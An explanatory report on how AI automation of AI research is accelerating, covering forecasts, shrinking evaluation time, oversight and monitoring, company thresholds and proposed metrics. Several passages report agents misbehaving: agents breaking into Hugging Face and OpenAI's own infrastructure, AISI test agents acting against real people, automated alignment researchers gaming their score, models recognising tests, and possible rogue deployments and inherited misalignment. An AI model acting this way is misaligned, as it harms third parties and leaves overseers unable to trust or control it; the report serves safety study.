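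Uplift, the measure closest to AI R&D automation, had reached only 17% of the predicted level by the team's own estimate, as the blog Second Thoughts points out. The blog adds that the 65% mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centres. Kokotajlo replied that revenue, which had since overtaken the prediction, matters too. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but indirect evidence about research.

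### The November revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. All six authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

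| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point on the capabilities index keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Existing model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

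The first row is the team's strongest argument, because it needs no feedback loop. If recent progress merely continues, it is enough.

The last row needs more caution because, under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive ones, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Keeping only the matching runs therefore discards nearly all of the model's simulated outcomes. Progress may really be that fast, but the 1.7 figure may also be too high, and METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3. Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why their model's forecast was inaccurate, and say that they published quickly and may have made errors.

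Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that they have updated too far. METR did not rule out experiment compute as a cause of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and in one model, doubling experiment compute relative to trend would by itself speed up progress 1.24-fold. Tadepalli also notes that METR's findings do not cover the step from automated AI research to expertise in everything else, where many sceptics expect the delay.

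Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down.

### Expectations inside the companies

In May 2026, Clark estimated a 60% or higher chance of AI R&D without human involvement by the end of 2028, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He expected a demonstration with a smaller model within a year or two. He bases this on scores rising together on many public benchmarks, a pattern he trusts more than any single benchmark.

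His main doubt was about creativity. AI had made discoveries mostly in mathematics and computer science, which might be unusually suited to it. He also found it mildly discouraging that nothing had matched the surprise move played by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. AI has since solved hundreds of open mathematics problems, which weakens the second point but not the first.

OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a goal, not a forecast, so missing it would not show that the company's expectations were wrong. OpenAI announced its research intern on schedule, though under a loose definition. Clark and OpenAI both know a good deal that outsiders don't, but they also have a commercial interest in people believing that their systems will soon be very capable.

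### The record so far

Recent forecasts of AI capability have more often been too slow than too fast. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Most members of a forecasting panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters did worst. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

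Careful forecasters close to the field made the same mistake. In 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* treated 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028 as unlikely. That outcome is now roughly on trend. If the time horizon doubles every three to four months from three hours in April 2026, it would reach a working month between September 2027 and March 2028.

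This record is a reason to take short timelines seriously, but it mostly concerns benchmarks and revenue. Forecasts of economic effects were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

### Capabilities and their effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would expect that contrast. They think AI will keep improving quickly but will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Kapoor and colleagues don't regard obstacles such as slow clinical trials as fixed, and want researchers to ask how trials could become faster. They object that forecasts of superintelligence often assume such obstacles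 away.

Lifland and colleagues can accept most of this, because a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is compatible with a forecast that hospitals will change slowly. AI companies can adopt a better agent for their own research without a clinical trial, so slow adoption elsewhere doesn't imply slow progress in AI research. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company.

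The main disagreement is over AI research itself. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones, and experts rejected both papers in the $3,000 trial Kapoor helped run. If they are right, extrapolating benchmark scores is a poor way to predict when AI can replace researchers. The forecasters' best reply is that Anthropic's models are already improving faster, even if agents still can't do some of the work alone. But people working with AI could produce that acceleration even if AI is far from able to replace them.

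Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended trials regularly with newer models. Success on month-long projects would be strong evidence against their view. In METR's pilot, the same result moved the superforecasters' forecasts most of the way to the experts' forecasts.

### How independent the forecasts are

Many of these forecasters rely on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research are both on the Georgetown report's author list. Kokotajlo also used Greenblatt's private estimate of uplift in his forecast, and Tadepalli used Greenblatt's model to criticise the November revision.

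METR supplied the time horizons, the pilot survey and the assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues call that assessment the biggest influence on their new dates, and according to Mowshowitz, many other people revised their timelines in response to it. An error in METR's judgement would spread to all of these forecasts, and outsiders would have trouble finding it because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

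The milestones are also hard to observe. Roughly, a superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. No company is likely to face that choice. Clark's version depends on what a system "could plausibly" do. OpenAI will judge for itself whether it has built an automated researcher, and could announce one in March 2028 when the AI Futures Project's milestone is still years away or was reached long before.

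## Consequences for safety when AI systems do the research

Some of the safety problems that people expect from automated AI research could arise long before a superhuman AI researcher exists. They begin once AI systems speed up progress or do more of the work than people can check. AI companies and their outside testers have already encountered a few of them.

### Less time to test each model

The AI Security Institute warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. If a thorough evaluation takes three months and the company keeps improving its models in the meantime, the results will describe a model that is three months old. The table shows how far ahead of that model the newest one would be if models normally gain 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

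| Pace of progress | Untested progress after three months | Points on the index | Evaluation time that would keep the gap at its normal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 months' worth | 3.75 | 3 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 months' worth | 7.5 | about 6 weeks |
| Four times as fast | 12 months' worth | 15 | about 3 weeks |

METR's estimate for Anthropic corresponds to the second row. The gap in the third row is nearly as large as the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Dangerous skills can appear within a much smaller gap, as exploit writing did between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

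Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days with a model before its release, instead of weeks. They often share a single access point with a usage cap, so they can't run large tests. Harder tests also cost more. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models, received a request for a hacking benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws, and one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. This doesn't show that automated research shortened testing times, since companies are also racing to get models to market.

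Agents can speed up testing too. If they did two of the three months' work four times as fast, the evaluation would take six weeks. At four times the normal pace of progress, the gap would then be six months' worth of progress instead of twelve. That is still twice the normal gap, because the remaining month of work takes as long as before.

Some of that remaining work is hard to speed up. The UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after agents in one of them acted against real people, which was not part of their task. It reported the incident in August 2026 and resumed most testing only around the start of October, after several teams had worked on tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Lawrence Chan,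 a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to work out how these models would behave outside tests, and running the same tests faster doesn't show that.

Testers could also start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important threshold, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. Earlier access would give testers more time with each model, though they would have to repeat some tests as training changed it.

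Even if developers tested their AI systems perfectly, the rest of society would have too little time to prepare. GovAI expects that an intelligence explosion could bring AI-enabled pandemics, attacks on critical infrastructure and large-scale job losses faster than society can adapt.

### OpenAI's pause and where the compute went

A company can also regain time by slowing down, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. In July, during safety testing, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

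The pause did not cover all research. Some work resumed under the new controls, and most of the reinforcement learning on Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August was used to test safety and security improvements. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs. It was also moving safety research into the new, more secure environments ahead of other work.

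On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking ability, and restricted the model to its more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this compute. Out of every 100 chips, the number used by Astra-class models fell from about 25 to 10 while the number used by the other models rose from about 75 to 88, so about 98 stayed in use.

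This shift to weaker models is a good outcome if the restriction is meant to contain one dangerous model. But if it is meant to give safety research time to catch up, the shift defeats much of its purpose, because a better training method found on one model may also work on the next. OpenAI similarly concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how companies use the compute that new controls free up. However, the data cover only one week at one company, and researchers might run out of useful work for the other models if a restriction lasted for months.

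### Oversight of work that nobody reads in full

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) divides oversight into three jobs: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterward. All three get harder as agents do more. If agents' output doubles while reviewers work the same hours, the share they can read halves. Anthropic's staff already produce more with agents than they could comfortably read, and the software company that ordered a doubling of output let people review a much smaller share of its code.

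AI companies therefore use other AI models as monitors. A monitor reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and raises an alert if something looks wrong. Monitoring works less well if the reasoning is missing or misleading. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected.

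OpenAI's new system shows how automated monitoring can save human attention. Before the July incident, the company did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools. Now detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring requires compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute it covers.

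In a made-up example, agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. Staff then check about 1,000 alerts a day instead of a million actions, and one harmful action gets through. If the agents become ten times as active and the monitor gets no better, staff face about 10,000 alerts a day and ten harmful actions get through. Agents also work fast, so one can do a lot in the hour that may pass before anyone stops it.

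Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) raises the possibility that models are becoming safer and harder to monitor at the same time. A model that misbehaved less often would need less monitoring. But developers learn how often a model misbehaves largely through tests and monitoring, so weaker monitoring also weakens the evidence that the model is safe.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed how much damage unsupervised agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have done. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how those models were used and monitored. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made these deployments very hard to stop,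 but expected this to change substantially within months. In November, METR reviewed a later report by Anthropic and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low.

### What one generation could pass to the next

The AI Security Institute points out that the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes its successor. A flaw in one model could then pass directly to the next, which can't happen when people build every model. A model with unwanted aims might pass them on through the data it writes, through the code that scores its successor during training, or by approving a successor it should have rejected.

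Researchers have observed several parts of this process separately. Claude writes most of Anthropic's production code, and AI systems also build training environments and grade other models' work. Training a model to misbehave on one narrow task can make it misbehave elsewhere, as the experiments with insecure code showed. Agents at OpenAI and at the UK AI Security Institute have done harmful things their operators did not intend.

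The rest of the argument is inference. To pass an unwanted aim on to its successor, a model would have to hold that aim across thousands of separate research tasks and act on it while people and monitors were checking some of its work. The aim would then have to survive the successor's training and testing. Good evidence for one of these steps would not establish the others.

Accidental inheritance requires fewer assumptions, because no model has to have goals for its successor. Clark notes that cheating is sometimes the best way for a model to succeed in a training environment, even when developers have tried hard to build a good one. If an agent builds environments with such flaws, its successor could learn to cheat, and cheating on code can lead to wider misbehaviour. The successor might then build flawed environments too. There is evidence for the individual steps in this process.

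Clark also argues that small errors could accumulate. If each generation has the probability a of staying as its developers intended, the probability that n generations in a row do so is:

aⁿ

If a is 99.9%, the result is about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. At one generation a month, 50 generations would take more than four years, so the danger in this example depends on a very long or very fast series of models.

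The formula also assumes that nobody ever repairs an inherited flaw. Suppose instead that each generation has a chance e of introducing a flaw, and that testing has a chance c of finding and removing one that is already there. The share of flawed models then settles at:

e / (e + c)

If e is 0.1% and c is 10%, the share of flawed models levels off at about 1%. If c is only 1%, it levels off at about 9%. The errors Clark describes therefore accumulate dangerously only if testing rarely catches them. That could happen if models also did the testing, since a model might overlook a flaw it shares with its successor. Keeping evaluation in the hands of people, or of models with a different origin, is therefore sensible, although people will find it harder to judge models much more capable than they are. Clark adds that current alignment methods may stop working once models are that capable.

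### Advantages that outsiders cannot see

AI companies can use their strongest models before anyone else does. OpenAI was running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by July 2026, and released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September. A head start of several weeks matters more when the company uses it to build the next model.

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and each company's progress becomes four times as fast once its AI systems reach a certain level of skill at research. In the three months after A reaches that level and before B does, A makes twelve months' worth of normal progress. A's lead has grown from three months' worth of progress to twelve, although B is still only three months behind on the calendar. If A's models kept making its research faster, the lead would keep growing.

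GovAI warns that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. It argues that such a lead could severely weaken the checks and balances between states, companies and branches of government, and that even the prospect of one could provoke international conflict. Clark expects a related problem even without a decisive lead. If people want more AI than the available chips can supply, someone has to decide who gets it, and he doubts that markets alone would distribute it in the way that is best for society.

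Outsiders see little of this. METR's assessment of the four companies was unusually informative because it covered models in internal use and did not depend on a public release. But METR let any company withdraw without public notice until the company had approved the use of its private information. METR also allowed redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. Chan told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side".

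Leads in AI development may be too small to become decisive. Kimi K3, for example, came close to the leading US models on popular benchmarks, although that comparison covers only models the US companies had released. Rivals can also learn from published research and hire the leading company's staff, and the leading company may run out of easy improvements first.

Releasing every strong model immediately would not clearly be safer. OpenAI restricted Astra because it might be very good at hacking, and a public release would have given that skill to attackers. Caution about a model can increase concentration, because people inside the company keep using it while outsiders wait. Telling regulators and the public what the model can do would reduce the secrecy without spreading the skill.

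### Agents as safety researchers

Agents that speed up AI research could also speed up safety research. OpenAI says that it is pursuing automated research partly for this reason, and that an automated AI researcher could, for example, help defend critical infrastructure against dangerous agents. The company also admits that it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and cannot assume that safety research will keep pace. According to Fortune (2026), many safety experts fear recursive self-improvement for that reason.

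The most concrete test of the idea is Anthropic's trial on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, in which agents closed 97% of the gap and two researchers 23%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains the choice of problem: the weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI system that is smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the design in more detail:

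1. The teacher was a model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was one with 4 billion. The student had to learn from the teacher's fallible judgements which of two chat replies people would prefer.
2. The two researchers tuned four methods from earlier papers.
3. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 each got a separate workspace, the code for existing methods and a vague direction to explore. They shared findings and code with one another.
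4. The agents devised their own methods, trained students and sent the students' answers to a server. The server held the correct answers and returned the share of the gap closed. The agents could do this as often as they liked.

Without the different starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and closed a much smaller share of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the researchers had. A fixed workflow also made the agents less effective, because it stopped them from trying an idea in a smaller test before running a full one.

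The 97% figure probably overstates the agents' success, because an agent with unlimited attempts could keep whichever version happened to score best on the test data. Tests on other kinds of data are a better guide. The agents' best method closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, still about twice what the researchers' best method achieved there. Their second-best method closed 75% on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

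When the team applied one method from the trial to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was only half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had closed 78% of the gap and that another had closed 93%. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the agents' best ideas. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method poorly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit peculiarities of particular data and models.

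The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the student choose that answer without learning anything from the teacher. The team detected and disqualified such entries, but had not predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after the team fixed the environment. An automated safety researcher that games its score is especially worrying because people might rely on its results to decide whether another model is safe.

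### Whether safety work is as easy to check

Wen and colleagues chose their problem because a program could score it, and they say most alignment research today can't be scored this way. Anthropic goes further and contrasts alignment research, which often involves "fuzzier" problems, with capabilities research.

Some safety work is easy to score, such as finding software flaws or measuring how many planted violations a monitor catches, and some capability work is hard to score, as the agents' poor results on open-ended research projects showed. But a rising score is still better evidence of capability than of safety. Developers can often recognise a more capable model by what it does, whereas safety depends on what a model would do in situations that nobody has tested. A model might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

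The difference could leave safety research behind even if agents help with both. Suppose agents do checkable work ten times as fast, and that 80% of capability research is checkable but only 40% of safety research. The bottleneck formula then gives a speedup of about 3.6 times for capability research and 1.6 times for safety research. A company would have to more than double its other investment in safety research to keep the balance it had before. The two shares are invented, but any difference in this direction has the same kind of effect.

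Wen and colleagues think that running many cheap experiments might make up for the agents' lack of research taste. The scarce skill would then be designing evaluations that agents can't game, rather than proposing ideas. So far, understanding and checking the agents' methods has taken the team much less time than inventing them would have. The team expects this work to become harder if developers reward agents only for results, and suggests also training agents to keep their work understandable.

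A general solution to weak supervision might even make the fuzzier problems easier to automate, because people could use it to train agents to judge work that no program can score. But the team needed the correct answers to measure progress in the trial. People wouldn't have those answers for the problems where they would most need the method, so they would have to trust that it works there because it worked on checkable problems.

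## Company thresholds, outside reviews and proposed measurements

AI companies have tried to limit these risks by deciding in advance how much automation should trigger stronger precautions. They use different measures to set their thresholds, and each company largely judges for itself whether it has reached its own threshold.

### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for AI that automates research in fields where sudden progress could threaten international security, such as energy, weapons and AI itself. For now the company checks only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than the others. Anthropic can reach the threshold in either of two ways:

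- Replacement: its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- Dramatic acceleration: its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much. That period has to span at least three generations of models. It also has to be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend has to look likely to accelerate further.

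Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years give 81-fold growth, which the company would have to achieve in one. If training compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years. Meeting this test is therefore much harder than doubling researchers' productivity.

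The July revision clarified how the threshold applies if AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose ideas become so hard to find that progress without AI would fall from 15 points a year to 7.5, and AI brings it back to 15. Progress would be twice as fast as without AI, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend may continue without accelerating. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

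This makes sense for detecting an intelligence explosion, but less so for the other dangers of automated research. In the example, agents do a lot of work that people may be unable to check, even though progress is no faster than before.

### What Anthropic would have to do

The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's plans for this level of automation include ambitious security research, keeping records of all critical AI development, and using AI to search those records for signs of misconduct by staff or models. It also plans systematic tests for dangerous tendencies, and risk reports that at least one outside party reviews.

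The industry-wide recommendations are stricter. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that even a state-backed thief or the developer's own chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard alone, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

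Crossing the threshold would therefore not automatically stop development. Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor without strong safety measures, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

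The firmest consequence of crossing the threshold is outside review. If a risk report covers models past the threshold and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must receive a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. The policy does not guarantee a review if Anthropic concludes that a model has not crossed the threshold, although an outside check would be especially useful then. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at any time. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

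### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement, "High" and "Critical". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says a model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. "Critical" requires either an AI research scientist better than any person or several months in which the company makes generational improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024.

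OpenAI's "High" level measures help to researchers, while Anthropic's doubling test measures the resulting progress. A given labour uplift produces a smaller acceleration in progress, so a company could reach "High" long before it met Anthropic's test. "High" is equivalent to one assistant per researcher, which at most doubles the research workforce. That is close to the uplift of about 1.7 implied by OpenAI's November staff survey. "Critical" is harder to reach than Anthropic's test because it requires a fivefold speed-up rather than a twofold one.

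Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers machine-learning R&D. Chan and colleagues report that the 2025 version recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Stronger security makes such a model harder to steal but does not slow the developer's own use of it.

### A survey of 16 people

The dispute over Anthropic's threshold began with the company's *Risk Report* (February 2026). It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D "very low", on the grounds that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model, was far from able to automate R&D fully.

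Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. The model scored close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. In another, it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out a match if the score had been below 0.6. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought better scaffolding and tools could make the model a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff said the model could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

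METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have looked the same if all 16 had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but following up only the answers that implied more risk could bias the result downwards. One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic still counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. In the survey, Anthropic also told staff that the purpose was to help rule a higher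 risk level in or out, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

METR's most important objection, which would have applied even to a perfect survey, was that Anthropic had argued only that AI could not fully automate research. Progress could still accelerate enormously if AI did all the coding, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. The February report did find the pace of progress "relatively steady", but with low confidence.

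METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. Evidence from public use is little help in assessing a new model because it arrives only after release. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had announced the stronger Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

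Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but the review was published without redactions. METR said it wanted later agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not block a whole review.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

The debate then shifted from what a model could replace to how fast progress was. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* covered its models as of 15 July. SiliconANGLE reports that the company did not think the pace had doubled since before AI sped it up, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) instead describes research as less than twice as fast as it would be without AI. The difference matters because, under the July revision, only a doubling of the actual pace can meet the test.

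METR reviewed the relevant section in November with access to the private version. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's "early warning threshold", presumably the doubling of progress. These conclusions are compatible because a model can help double the pace of research without being able to cause a catastrophe, and an early warning threshold is only useful if models cross it before they become dangerous.

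By then the two sides were close, and METR's estimate of the acceleration was too imprecise to show whether Anthropic had crossed a sharp threshold.

In the same week, Anthropic moved closer to METR's position. According to Cotra, the company wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies have a legal reason to warn investors about anything that might happen, so the phrase calls for some caution, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the threshold is still far away.

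Cotra goes further and argues that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold already. The policy requires only that a large contribution from automation be plausible, and METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration would easily satisfy that part of the threshold. Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

This argument's weak point is its comparison period. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, but the earlier period METR used may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If Anthropic once improved by 20 points a year for three generations of models, its current pace of about 29 points a year would be less than 1.5 times as fast, and it would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic could settle this by publishing its baseline rate.

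The dates also differ, since Anthropic's August report described its models in July and METR's main estimate extends to October. Anthropic could therefore have been right in August even if Cotra is right today.

### Fourteen things to measure

An acceleration test shows that something has changed but reveals little about how the work is done or whether people still understand it. Chan and colleagues, several of them at GovAI, propose 14 metrics to provide that information. They are especially interested in the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

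Companies would have to collect most of the data. Outside groups could run some of the tests and estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources.

| Metric | What it could reveal | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Which research tasks AI could do | Companies, outside testers | Tests are tidier than real work and can leak into training data |
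| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | Companies, outside researchers | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
| Staged sabotage | How much sabotage the company's oversight catches | Companies | A model told to sabotage may act differently from one that does so unprompted |
| Misalignment tests | Whether models tend to deceive or cheat | Companies, outside testers | Models may recognise the test |
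| Compute efficiency | How much less compute the same score takes each year | Companies, outside researchers | The cause may not be AI, and the best possible score may not have risen |
| Staff surveys | Where staff think AI speeds them up | Companies | People misjudge the gain |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether AI influences choices such as launching a training run | Companies | Staff may play down AI's role |
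| Researchers' use of time | Whether they now mostly direct and check AI | Companies | Time spent says little about quality |
| Defects in AI-made work | How many errors get past review | Companies | Reviewers may miss errors typical of AI |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI undermines real research | Companies | Models may hide it, and honest mistakes may look like it |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether fewer people do the work, and who benefits from AI | Companies, outsiders using public records | Staff may become more valuable until AI can do everything |
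| Use of compute | Whether internal agents take a growing share | Companies, outsiders making estimates | Changes in customer demand also affect the shares |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | Companies | Larger training runs or dearer chips also raise it |
| AI permissions | What AI may do without approval | Companies | Approval may be a formality |

Compute's share of research spending shows why one metric is rarely enough. Suppose a company spends $600 million on research compute and $400 million on staff and other research costs, so compute accounts for 60%. If it spends another $1 billion on a larger training run, the share rises to 80% without any further automation. Data on how the company uses its compute would distinguish this increase from one caused by a shift towards agents.

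Defect rates are easier to interpret when a company records how carefully it reviewed each piece of work. For example, if 2% of fully reviewed AI code has a defect, compared with 6% of unreviewed code, a company that goes from reviewing everything to reviewing half will see its overall rate double to 4%, even though the agents are no worse at programming. The company would then need to review more code rather than improve the model.

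Comparing safety and capability teams could also show whether AI helps safety research less. A company could ask both teams the same questions about their speed and run tests based on both kinds of work. Chan and colleagues consider this one of the more neglected uses of the metrics. The figures Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 mostly describe how much work AI does and provide much less evidence on whether oversight keeps up.

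Even the full set of metrics could give late warning, because most of them measure automation that has already happened. They could also rise steadily while one task that only people can do holds back progress. If AI then learned that task, research could suddenly become much faster while the metrics barely changed. A company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention, so Chan and colleagues recommend that outsiders check the results.

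### Legal duties and voluntary promises

Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, and its board can change it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act creates a legal duty. As Chan and colleagues explain, each large frontier developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This duty is relevant to automated research because companies can use a model for research long before they release it to the public.

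But the duty does not set a limit like Anthropic's doubling test, and a developer could describe its method without publishing the findings, such as how much of its research is done by agents. Toner and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the early transparency laws did not focus on signs of AI R&D automation, and that the public depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of pretraining compute, but that would not show how much compute a company gives to its research agents.

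Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting on four of the more sensitive metrics: AI's role in major decisions, subversion incidents, the use of compute, and compute's share of research spending. Governments could publish industry-wide figures to protect trade secrets, but these can hide a change at a single company. If one of five equally large companies raised the share of its compute used by research agents from 10% to 20% and the other four stayed at 10%, the industry-wide figure would rise only to 12%.
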